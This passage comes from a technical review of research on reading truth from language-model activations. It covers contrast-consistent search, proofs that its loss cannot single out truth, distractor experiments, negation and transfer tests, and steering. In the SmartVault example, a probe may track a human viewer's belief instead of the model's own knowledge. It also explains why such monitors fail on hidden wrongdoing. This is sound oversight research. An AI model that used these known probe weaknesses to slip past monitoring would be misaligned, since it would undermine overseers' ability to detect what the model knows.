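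The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe that gave 0.1 to every true text and 0.9 to every false one would have the same loss as a probe that gave 0.9 to the true texts and 0.1 to the false ones. Burns and colleagues report the higher of the two possible accuracies on each test set, which uses the test labels to make one binary choice. They also describe a way to make the choice without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The side where the probe puts the joined statement is therefore the false side. This requires a model that can evaluate "and". It also doesn't help separate truth from human opinion, because people who reject either statement also reject the joined one.

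### Gains over asking the model

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which covered film and product reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. On average across the other five, the answer to which the model gave the higher probability was right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after they shifted the cut-off so that half of the predictions fell on each side. CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Logistic regression trained on the same activations with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' adjusted answers and a supervised probe. CCS beat the model's answers by 12.7 points on T5 but did 2.2 points worse than them on RoBERTa.

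A gain of four points on questions that the models mostly answer correctly is weak evidence about ELK, which concerns knowledge that a model's answers don't reveal. Two other experiments come closer to testing this. In one, the researchers put absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, the absurd answers had little effect on most of the other models, and correct answers in the same position affected UnifiedQA similarly, so the prefix may have lowered its accuracy simply because it was unusual. CCS also lost accuracy, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when it used activations from the part of UnifiedQA that generates the answer instead of the part that processes the question.

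The other experiment used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. The researchers gave it product reviews with no words missing, so there was little reason to expect its output to reflect whether a review was positive. The output was still right 71.6% of the time, but CCS was right 93.7% of the time. This is good evidence that CCS can recover information that a model's output conveys poorly, though any reader can check whether a review is positive.

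The consistency loss contributed little to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues also tried a method without it, which takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and uses the first principal component of these differences, much as representation engineering does. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy, about one point below CCS.

### The few-features argument

Burns recognised that a model might also represent what people believe, and that CCS could find that feature instead. Burns suspected that 2022 models had a feature for roughly what a human would call true, but no separate feature for their own view. If so, high accuracy on those models can't show that CCS would find the model's own view in a later model that had both features.

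Burns was optimistic because such a model would probably have only a few truth-like features. It would often be useful for the model to represent whether a statement is true and whether a human would accept it, but rarely whether Bill Gates would accept it, unless the text had mentioned him. Researchers could then list the candidates, for example by finding one direction that has a low CCS loss and searching for others uncorrelated with it. Choosing from the list would take little information, since three yes-no facts are enough to pick one of eight candidates and ten are enough for 1,024. One such fact might be whether a candidate's predictions stay confident on questions too hard for people.

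Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, disagree that the features would be few, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. They seem right, but the number of candidates matters less than whether the model's own view is among them and whether anyone can recognise it. The search for uncorrelated directions could find informed opinion and then miss the view of a capable model, because the two would agree on most questions and so be strongly correlated.

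### A perfect loss for any yes-or-no property

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the CCS loss can't single out truth. Take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and consider a probe with

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

A probe can give a question's "Yes" text the probability h and its "No" text 1 − h, where an arbitrary rule sets h to 0 or 1 for each question. The consistency loss is then (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0. The confidence loss is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The average of the two estimates is h, so the probe's answer follows the rule. For example, the rule could set h to 1 when the question has an even number of letters and to 0 otherwise. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the probe gives its "Yes" text a 1 and its "No" text a 0. "Is Paris in France?" has 15, so the two values are reversed. Both losses are 0 for both questions,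 although the probe gets the second one wrong.

Actual CCS probes output numbers strictly between 0 and 1, so a second theorem starts from an arbitrary probe. Wherever that probe's answer differs from the rule's, a new probe replaces both probabilities with 1 minus themselves. The new probe follows the rule on every question and has the same loss as the original. For instance, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sums, 1.1 and 0.9, both differ from 1 by 0.1, so the consistency loss is 0.01 in each case.

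The proof requires a small correction to the confidence loss. The original loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1, so it would be 0.04 before the change and 0.01 after it. Farquhar and colleagues replace it with the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.01 both times. The original also had an odd side effect, which was that among probes that output the same probability for every statement, the total loss was lowest at 0.4 instead of 0.5.

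ARC objected to consistency checks because a bad reporter could give whatever answers pass them. The theorems prove a precise version of this for the CCS loss, but they show only that such probes exist. A linear probe can compute a rule on new questions only if the activations contain a suitable direction, and few models probably have one for whether the number of letters is even. The theorems therefore refute the argument that the CCS loss guarantees finding truth, but CCS may still usually find it for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the choice between equally good probes to inductive biases, which depend on the model, the prompt and the training procedure.

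The SmartVault shows how these biases could favour the wrong feature. Suppose the predictor's activation is again (t, 3h), with t for its own verdict and h for the viewer's, after "Is the diamond safe? Yes", and (−t, −3h) after "No". A probe with weights (1, 0) reads the predictor's verdict, and one with weights (0, 1) reads the viewer's. Both are perfectly consistent, even when a robber has faked the picture. But the first probe's scores are 1 and −1, giving probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, while the second's are 3 and −3, giving 0.95 and 0.05. Their confidence losses are 0.07 and 0.002. Tripling the first probe's weights would remove the difference, but training that starts from short weight vectors will tend to reach a low loss sooner by using the larger number. Unlabelled cases of tampering don't help here, because nothing in the loss favours t in those cases.

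### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models by applying CCS and two other unsupervised methods to Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) and two versions of T5. They trained each method from 50 random starting points. In the first experiment, the prompts asked whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. On Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts by their last word with 100% accuracy.

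The result is puzzling because both texts in a pair end in the same word, so its effect should cancel out. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests an explanation, which is that a model may also represent combinations of features, such as "either 'positive' with 'Banana' or 'negative' with 'Shed'". For a Banana review, this combination is present in the "positive" text and absent from the "negative" one, and for a Shed review the reverse is true. A probe that reads the combination is therefore consistent and confident, but its answers depend only on the added word.

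No real dataset would contain such words, so in the next experiment Farquhar and colleagues inserted an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised probes on Chinchilla mostly predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting the review's sentiment. On T5-FLAN-XXL, a T5 model trained to follow instructions, stating the opinion once did not have this effect, but repeating it five times gave a similar result. The researchers note that the probes may have been detecting whether the word at the end matched the word Alice used, rather than representing her belief.

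The prompts in a third experiment did not include Alice's opinion on the question at hand. The task was to name the topic of a passage, and according to the examples in the prompt, Alice dislikes capitalism and answers wrongly whenever the topic is a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did relatively well on other topics. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. This is the weakest of the three results, because the two other unsupervised methods kept their high accuracy, as did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL. It is also the closest to what worries ELK researchers, since the probe has to pick up an opinion that the model infers.

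The last change was one an ordinary user might make. Farquhar and colleagues asked about common misconceptions, with or without a preface telling "Professor Smith" to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. The preface improved accuracy on Chinchilla. If the probes measured a stable body of knowledge, the preface should have made little difference.

### Removing the distraction

Supervised probes did well in all of these experiments, so the right answer could be read from some direction, but the unsupervised methods failed to choose that direction. Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the competing features beforehand. They averaged the two activations in each pair, which should cancel whatever differs between the texts, including their truth, and leave what they share, such as the word "Banana". They then grouped pairs with similar averages and applied CCS's normalisation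 separately within each group. The table shows the accuracies on Mistral-7B, with film reviews in the top two rows and general-knowledge claims in the bottom two.

| Prompt | CCS | CCS with grouping | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word added | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion added | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Plain question | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Professor Smith | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

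Grouping recovers much of the lost accuracy when the distraction divides the prompts into distinct sets. It doesn't help with the Professor Smith effect, which involves no added feature to remove. The supervised probe is equally accurate on both prompts, which suggests that the preface changes how prominent the answer is in the activations, not whether it is present. Laurito and colleagues also found smaller effects than Farquhar and colleagues had. On Mistral-7B, Alice's opinion made most CCS probes inaccurate, but only a few had learned to predict her opinion. Laurito and colleagues say their method can't separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

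Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested what each part of the CCS loss does. They trained CCS on Llama-2-7B with nine datasets and 30 random starts each. Accuracy averaged at least 99% on simple statements about cities, translations and number comparisons, but 59% on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, and 54% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed each loss in turn on five of the datasets where CCS worked. Accuracy on the city statements was still 98% with only the confidence loss, which was meant to prevent a useless answer, but fell to 70% with only the consistency loss, which was supposed to identify truth.

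Schouten and Bloem argue that consistency alone is too easy to achieve. Along a direction where the activations barely vary, every probability is close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1 regardless of what the texts contain. The confidence loss steers the probe towards directions with large variation, and contrast pairs often vary most in truth because the experimenter built them to differ in truth. Schouten and Bloem therefore measure consistency relative to variation, looking for directions along which the sum of the two activations in a pair varies much less than the activations do separately. A standard matrix calculation (an eigenproblem) finds and ranks all such directions at once, with no random starting point. The method's accuracy matches that of CCS where CCS is reliable, and falls between the best and worst CCS runs elsewhere.

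The ranking helps explain the failure on COPA, where two directions stood out. The top one tracked whether an answer described something pleasant. Given "The host served dinner to his guests", it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs. This is a small version of the list of candidates Burns had in mind. But the researchers worked out what each direction meant by reading examples and checking against the labels, so they still relied on knowledge that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

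*Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) applies CCS's negation rule to a model's chains of reasoning, and adds rules for chains that reach the same answer and chains that reach different answers. Such rules would exclude Banana and Shed. Farquhar and colleagues expected researchers to add constraints, and argued that a feature for somebody's beliefs would tend to satisfy any rule that knowledge satisfies. Nobody has proved this for every possible rule, but it is hard to think of a logical rule that a well-informed person's opinions would regularly break and a model's would not. A CCS probe could therefore be detecting somebody else's beliefs, so *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) goes too far in treating the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of the truth.

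### Retests on harder data

A newer method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for true-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), it scored 77% on school mathematics problems, where CCS scored 67%, and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, where CCS scored 63%. However, it relies on the model's predictions of text instead of its activations, and labels that people commonly give could also be easy to predict from one another.

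Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test sets are too convenient. They built harder ones and tried CCS, principal components, several ways of prompting, and probes trained on easy labelled questions. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem. Most lost less than 5 points when the change was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a different tense. These results fit the idea that the methods follow whatever is most prominent. With prompts about whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

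Another test measured how well the methods could tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. Anyone looking for rare tampering would face the same imbalance. No method trained on these sets exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Imbalance didn't always hurt performance. The researchers were surprised that CCS did about as well or better when every mathematics solution in its training set was wrong. It did much worse when every solution was right.

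CCS directions can also stop working as a conversation goes on. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), 70 of 100 CCS runs reached at least 90% accuracy on general factual questions asked on their own. After longer conversations, the directions from these successful runs often did worse than chance on the same kind of question.

Canavan and colleagues then mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no agreed answer. All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods were about as confident about the value judgments as about the mathematics. This weakens Burns's plan to recognise the model's own view by its confidence on questions that people can't answer, because a probe can be confident even when a question has no agreed answer.

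Combining several probes, or adding some easy labelled questions to the CCS loss, helped in some of these tests but not in others. The researchers could tell when these changes helped only because they had kept the correct answers. People want unsupervised methods for situations where there would be no such answers, such as catching an AI that breaks the law in ways no human would notice. In those situations, a probe that tracked the wrong feature could go undetected until it caused serious harm.

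## Tests of whether truth directions transfer and whether models use them

A direction that separates true from false statements about cities might reflect truth, or only something that correlates with truth in those statements. Researchers use two main tests to learn more. In a transfer test, they fit the direction on one kind of statement and use it to score another kind. In an intervention test, they change the model's activations along the direction and see what happens to the output.

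### What each design can show

A successful transfer test rules out any feature that matches truth in the training statements but not in the test statements. The direction could still track a feature that matches truth in both, such as whether informed people accept the statement. A failed transfer test is harder to interpret. The model may represent truth differently in the two kinds of statement, or it may have one truth direction that the fitting method mixed with something else.

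Neither result shows whether the model uses the direction. Walker, Humayun and colleagues prove in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) that linear separation at one layer is not enough for a network to use a feature. For example, if all the weights in a later layer are zero, that layer maps two perfectly separated groups to the same point, so the difference between them can't affect the output.

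Intervention tests address this. The experimenter can add a multiple of the direction to an activation x, or remove the part of x that lies along it. If v is the direction scaled to length 1, removal replaces x with

x − (v·x)v

For v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the dot product is 2, so removal subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v. If the model called a statement true before the edit and calls it false afterwards, something in the edited numbers affects its answer. That may not be the model's record of the fact, because many other things affect whether a model answers "true".

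A direction that passes both tests could still represent somebody else's opinion, and the model might use it only to choose an answer word. Such a direction would not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for a belief.

### From numbers to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran both kinds of test on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used sets of simple, uncontroversial statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and trained probes on one set at a time. On the two larger models, logistic regression, difference-of-means and CCS probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have little in common, so this is strong evidence against many narrow explanations of the probes' accuracy.

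The probes might still have been detecting how probable the text was. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between truth and probability was 0.95 for the Spanish statements but −0.89 for the negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark trained another probe on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely word or the 100th most likely. It did worse than chance on sets where truth and probability conflicted, so truth probes that succeed there must be using something other than probability.

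The results also depended on model size. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions, so a probe trained on one kind would get the other backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models represent something less abstract than truth, such as whether two things are closely associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China", but only the first statement is true. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, which fits this explanation. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the statements were all uncontroversial, so the tests could not distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

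### Negation

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) had reported much worse results. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes, which are small nonlinear neural networks, for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained the probes on plain statements about several topics, then tested them on plain and negated statements about a topic left out of training. They then trained new probes on all the plain statements, including the ones whose negations they would test, and on negated statements about one other topic. The table gives the range of accuracies across three layers.

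| Topic | Plain statements, new topic | Negated statements, same probes | Negated statements, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Five of the six results in the middle column are below chance. The results in the last column are more damaging, because those probes were trained on every fact in its plain form and on negated statements about another topic. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth only in the training data.

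Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that the model has two truth-related directions. The sign of one reverses in negated statements and the sign of the other doesn't. To see how this explains the failures, let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

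τg + τps

where g is the general truth direction and s is the one that reverses. Among plain statements, the true and false averages differ by 2(g + s), so the difference of means points along g + s. Among negated statements, the averages differ by 2(g − s). If we take w = g + s, the gap between the probe's average scores for true and false negated statements is

(g + s)·2(g − s) = 2(|g|² − |s|²)

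As in the SmartVault example, the outcome therefore depends on which feature is larger. The probe works on negated statements if g is longer than s, can't separate the averages if g and s are the same length, and gets the labels backwards if s is longer.

The remedy is to train on both plain and negated statements and account for negation. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) describes the resulting procedure, which subtracts the average activation, fits one direction to the truth labels and another to whether the statement is negated, and combines the two scores in a final classifier. Bürger and colleagues reported 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

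These results were less general than the title suggested. Two years later, Bürger stress-tested lie detectors with von Klinski and colleagues, and they concluded that current ones "are far from reliable".

Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. In layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reversing direction accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. In layer 12, the only layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed, each accounts for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounts for more than the reversing one. If we treat these shares as squared lengths, the formula predicts that a probe trained on plain statements will classify negated ones backwards in early layers, do no better than chance around layer 12 and succeed in later layers. This fits the nearly zero AUROC in layers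 4 to 10 and the good transfer in the middle layers. The two-direction account therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed way of storing truth.

### Whether the probe or the model is at fault

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, so the failures on negation come more from the model than from the probe. They compared eight Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using three linear probes and a small neural network. On six topics, including animals, chemical symbols and inventors, they trained the probes on plain statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5.

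By this standard, the probes failed on all six topics for both versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the four probes performed almost identically. Bao and colleagues also trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. For statements about animals, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. This shows that simple probes can't produce a truth direction from just any network.

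The trend is clear, but an AUROC just above 0.5 would be nearly useless for detecting falsehoods. Bao and colleagues also tested only one layer of each model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they chose layer 13, where the balance between the two directions is only beginning to shift, so their partial success on that model might reflect the layer more than the model's ability. The layer is less likely to explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used the last, fourth-from-last and eighth-from-last layers. An older model or more flexible probes may explain those results, but nobody has varied the model, layer and probe together.

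Bao and colleagues also found that probes trained on single statements transferred to pairs joined by "and" or "or", though they did worse on "or" pairs for three topics. The same probes transferred to multiple-choice exam questions, trivia, and questions about a passage in the prompt. On the exam questions, they had a higher AUROC than probes trained on other questions from the same exam collection. This counts against the idea that probes trained on single statements only detect the format of simple statements.

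A practical test gave more modest results. Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer trivia questions, 20 times each, and kept only the answers that a probe classified as true. This raised accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1%. The probe accepted 80% of all answers, so it kept about 93% of the correct ones but also about 65% of the wrong ones. It is useful as a filter, but far from a reliable guide to which answers the model believes, if the model has a belief about each one.

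### Where transfer breaks

To find out when transfer fails, Poulis and colleagues varied how much work it takes to check a statement. They tested two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The simplest statements were about which country a city is in, and others negated or joined such statements. Counting statements had the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Arithmetic statements had one, two or three operations, as in "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", and false answers were off by at most 10. The table gives results from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

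| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic | Plain, negated and joined city statements | 0.96 |
| Counting in a list of two | Counting in a list of five | 0.57 |
| Counting in a list of five | Counting in a list of five | 0.82 |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | under 0.65 |

Probes trained on simple statements about cities transferred well to negated and joined statements, and probes trained on one-step arithmetic transferred to facts about cities. But a probe trained on lists of two cities did little better than chance on lists of five. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in a given country without counting. Poulis and colleagues then tried lists of three and four, and found that most of the drop in performance appeared with three.

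A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the problem there can't be that the activations lack information about truth. On the harder arithmetic, Llama may not have worked out whether the answer is right, which would leave no knowledge for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the models' own answers, so they can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the probe failed to find it. The harder statements were also longer, so length may have contributed.

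Related research uses probes to predict whether the model's own answer is correct, instead of whether a statement in the prompt is true. In a 2025 paper, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues found that such probes transfer only between tasks that need similar skills, and other researchers have found nearly perpendicular correctness directions for different tasks. More varied training may help. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which probes for a single task failed to transfer, but training on more than 40 datasets improved the results. Varied training rules out only features that fail to match truth somewhere in the training data, and a feature that tracks informed opinion may match it throughout.

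### When the premises change

The text before a statement can also change a probe's reading. Schouten and colleagues gave models a premise and then a hypothesis that the premise supports or contradicts. In one set, the premise describes a picture, for example "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis is "The children are wet". Nobody could know whether the children in an unseen picture are wet, so a belief about them should change after the premise. A reading that stayed the same would count against the probe as a measure of belief.

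The hypotheses in a second set were answers to school science questions. A logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B, trained on examples with premises, gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 when they appeared without premises. This rose to 0.92 after supporting premises and fell to 0.10 after contradicting ones. A probe trained on examples without premises also responded as expected, averaging 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. This sensitivity to premises is some evidence that the probes track what the model believes.

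The same probes' readings also changed in response to text that should have made no difference. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated premise, and compared the resulting change in the reading with the change caused by the relevant premise. For the probe trained without premises, random characters had 1.04 times the effect of the relevant premise, and unrelated premises had 0.90 times. For the probe trained with premises, the ratios fell to 0.52 and 0.58, still more than half the effect of the relevant premise. This counts against interpreting the reading as a belief, though the problem might lie in the probe rather than the model.

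In a harder case between these two, the prompt labels a true statement, such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", as incorrect. A model could follow that label or rely on what it learned in training. When the prompt labeled science premises as incorrect, the probe's average reading for the hypotheses they support was 0.60, compared with 0.92 when it labeled them as correct. The probe's readings therefore mostly followed the prompt's labels. In later layers, a version of the OLMo model trained to follow instructions was more sensitive to these labels than the version without that training.

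Following the prompt is reasonable when someone asks the model to assume something, but it is a problem for ELK because the text might be a false report. If a guard writes that the diamond is safe, a reading of the predictor's belief should change only as much as the predictor trusts the guard. A reading along a direction for "true according to this text" would change even if the predictor knew that the guard was lying. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was accurate but insensitive to the premises, so they could not isolate a reading of what the model would accept without the premises. Bao and colleagues' probes, in contrast, hardly reacted when three of the five worked examples in an exam prompt had wrong answers. But those examples were about other questions, so they gave the model no reason to change its view of the final question.

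Adding an instruction to the prompt can also change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple city statements, the directions they fitted to these prompts were almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements. Different ways of asking for a judgment gave similar directions. Much of the change came from the word "Answer:", since keeping the question but removing that word left the directions close to the original ones. This is probably because the model computes its reply at that point, so the probe may be detecting the upcoming answer. The instruction still improved some kinds of transfer, such as from two-step arithmetic to city statements, where the AUROC rose to 0.96.

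In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why truth and context might be connected. They trained a one-layer model on data where true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts in a few steps, then, over a much longer period, learned to separate true from false along a direction, which helped it predict later text. They also found signs of this pattern in ordinary pretrained models.

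On this account, the direction is useful because it helps the model predict whether more true statements will follow. That is a real use of truth, but it is close to a judgment about the writer, since in ordinary text a writer who repeats one popular misconception may well repeat others. A direction for "the sort of thing this kind of writer says" would help with prediction in the same way, and it might not match what the model believes.

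### Steering a model towards true answers

Li and colleagues made an early attempt to use truth directions to change a model's output. Their method, inference-time intervention, selects the attention heads whose probes are most accurate, usually 48. As the model generates each token, the method shifts each selected head's output along that head's truth direction by a fixed number of standard deviations. The table compares directions on LLaMA-7B. The score is the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always answering "I have no comment".

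| Direction added | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| CCS | 33.4% |
| Logistic regression probe | 34.8% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% |

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. The method adds the same vector for every question, so the vector can't contain the answers. The additional correct answers must come from information the model already had.

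It is less clear whether the vector makes the model rely on its own view or write like a careful person who avoids popular myths. When the model had to choose from a list of answers instead of writing its own, accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 28.8%, so some of the gain in written answers may have come from a change in style. Stronger steering led the model to answer "I have no comment" more often. The same directions also raised accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions that people had typed into Google, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia. But when each method could use 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, showing the model example answers scored 49.5%, against 43.5% for steering.

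### Changing the verdict on a single statement

In a more controlled test, Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that carry a model's verdict on a statement. They had the model label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, and replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The activations with a large effect on the model's answer were those for the city's name, the final answer, and the statement's last word and full stop, where the model could have summarised the whole sentence.

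They then shifted this group along directions from different probes, while the model judged statements about Spanish words. If D is the probability of answering "TRUE" minus the probability of answering "FALSE", the effect of making a false statement look true is

effect = (D after the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose D is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and an edit raises the D of false statements to 0.4. The effect is then 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the edit did not change D, and 1 means it raised the D of false statements to that of true ones. The table gives some of the results for the two larger models.

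| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
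| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction fitted to statements about cities can therefore change the model's verdict on a statement about a Spanish word, which transfer tests alone could not show. The edit comes before the words "This statement is:", so it can't work simply by raising the score of "TRUE" when the model answers. This makes it better evidence that the model uses the direction than an edit at the answer would be.

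The table also shows that logistic regression and difference of means classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but on the 13-billion-parameter model their effects differed by a factor of up to six. Part of the reason may be that the best direction for reading a feature is often not the best one for changing it. Suppose an activation is (τ + f, f), where τ is 1 or −1 for truth and f is an unrelated feature that averages zero. The direction (1, −1) reads τ perfectly because f cancels out, and logistic regression will tend towards this direction. But adding it to the activation raises τ by 2 and lowers f by 1. The difference of means points along (1, 0), which reads τ less well because f interferes, but adding it changes only τ.

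In Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues moved the activations for a premise towards falsehood and measured how the probe's reading for a hypothesis changed. The probe gave a lower probability to hypotheses that the premise supports and a higher probability to those it contradicts, as expected if the model draws conclusions from the premise. This is closer to how beliefs work than a change in the model's "TRUE" or "FALSE" answer. But the largest change was about ten percentage points, and a direction that represents "true according to this text" would give the same result.

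### Truth cones

A model might have several directions that each control its answers. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for such directions in Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They trained vectors to control the model's answer, rather than fitting directions to labelled activations. Adding the vector was meant to make the model answer "Yes" to false statements, and removing it was meant to make the model answer "No" to true ones. The loss also penalised changes in the model's replies to unrelated instructions.

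The researchers trained sets of up to five mutually perpendicular vectors. Each set defines a cone, which consists of every combination of its vectors with weights of zero or more. They tested 64 random combinations from each cone. Across cones of one to five dimensions, the edits changed 100% of the answers for Qwen2.5-7B and at least 97.3% for Gemma-2-9B. They were less effective on smaller models, changing only 27.1% of answers for Gemma-2-2B with a five-dimensional cone. The edits hardly changed replies to unrelated instructions.

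Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that truth has more than one dimension in these models. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each larger cone had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means, while the others had similarities of around a billionth. Even random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the training procedure probably forced the later vectors to be perpendicular to the difference of means. The near-zero values are therefore weak evidence about how the model represents truth.

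The larger problem is that the procedure selects for vectors that change whether the model answers "Yes" or "No", and such a vector may carry no information about truth. Suppose an activation is (t, a), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and a, a general tendency to agree, is always 1. The model answers "Yes" if t + a is above 1.5.

| Statement and edit | t + a | Answer |
|---|---|---|
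| True, no edit | 2 | Yes |
| False, no edit | 0 | No |
| False, 2 added to a | 2 | Yes |
| True, a removed | 1 | No |

The direction (0, 1) passes both of Yu and colleagues' tests, although every statement has the same value along it, so it would have an AUROC of 0.5 as a truth probe. Removing the direction has an effect because it sets a to zero, which never occurs naturally. Setting a to its average would change nothing.

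When Yu and colleagues allowed any answer, the edited models sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein", so the vectors do more than raise the score of one English word. They could still control agreement instead of truth. One way to check would be to ask the models whether each statement is false. Pushing a false statement towards truth should then produce "No", while pushing the model towards agreement should produce "Yes".

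### Failed interventions

Even if an edit has no effect, the model may still contain the information and use it. The model might store two copies of its verdict, as in the activation (t, t), and answer according to the sign of their sum. Removing either copy alone leaves the answer unchanged, so an experimenter who tests them separately could wrongly conclude that neither matters. A later layer could also recompute the verdict from earlier words.

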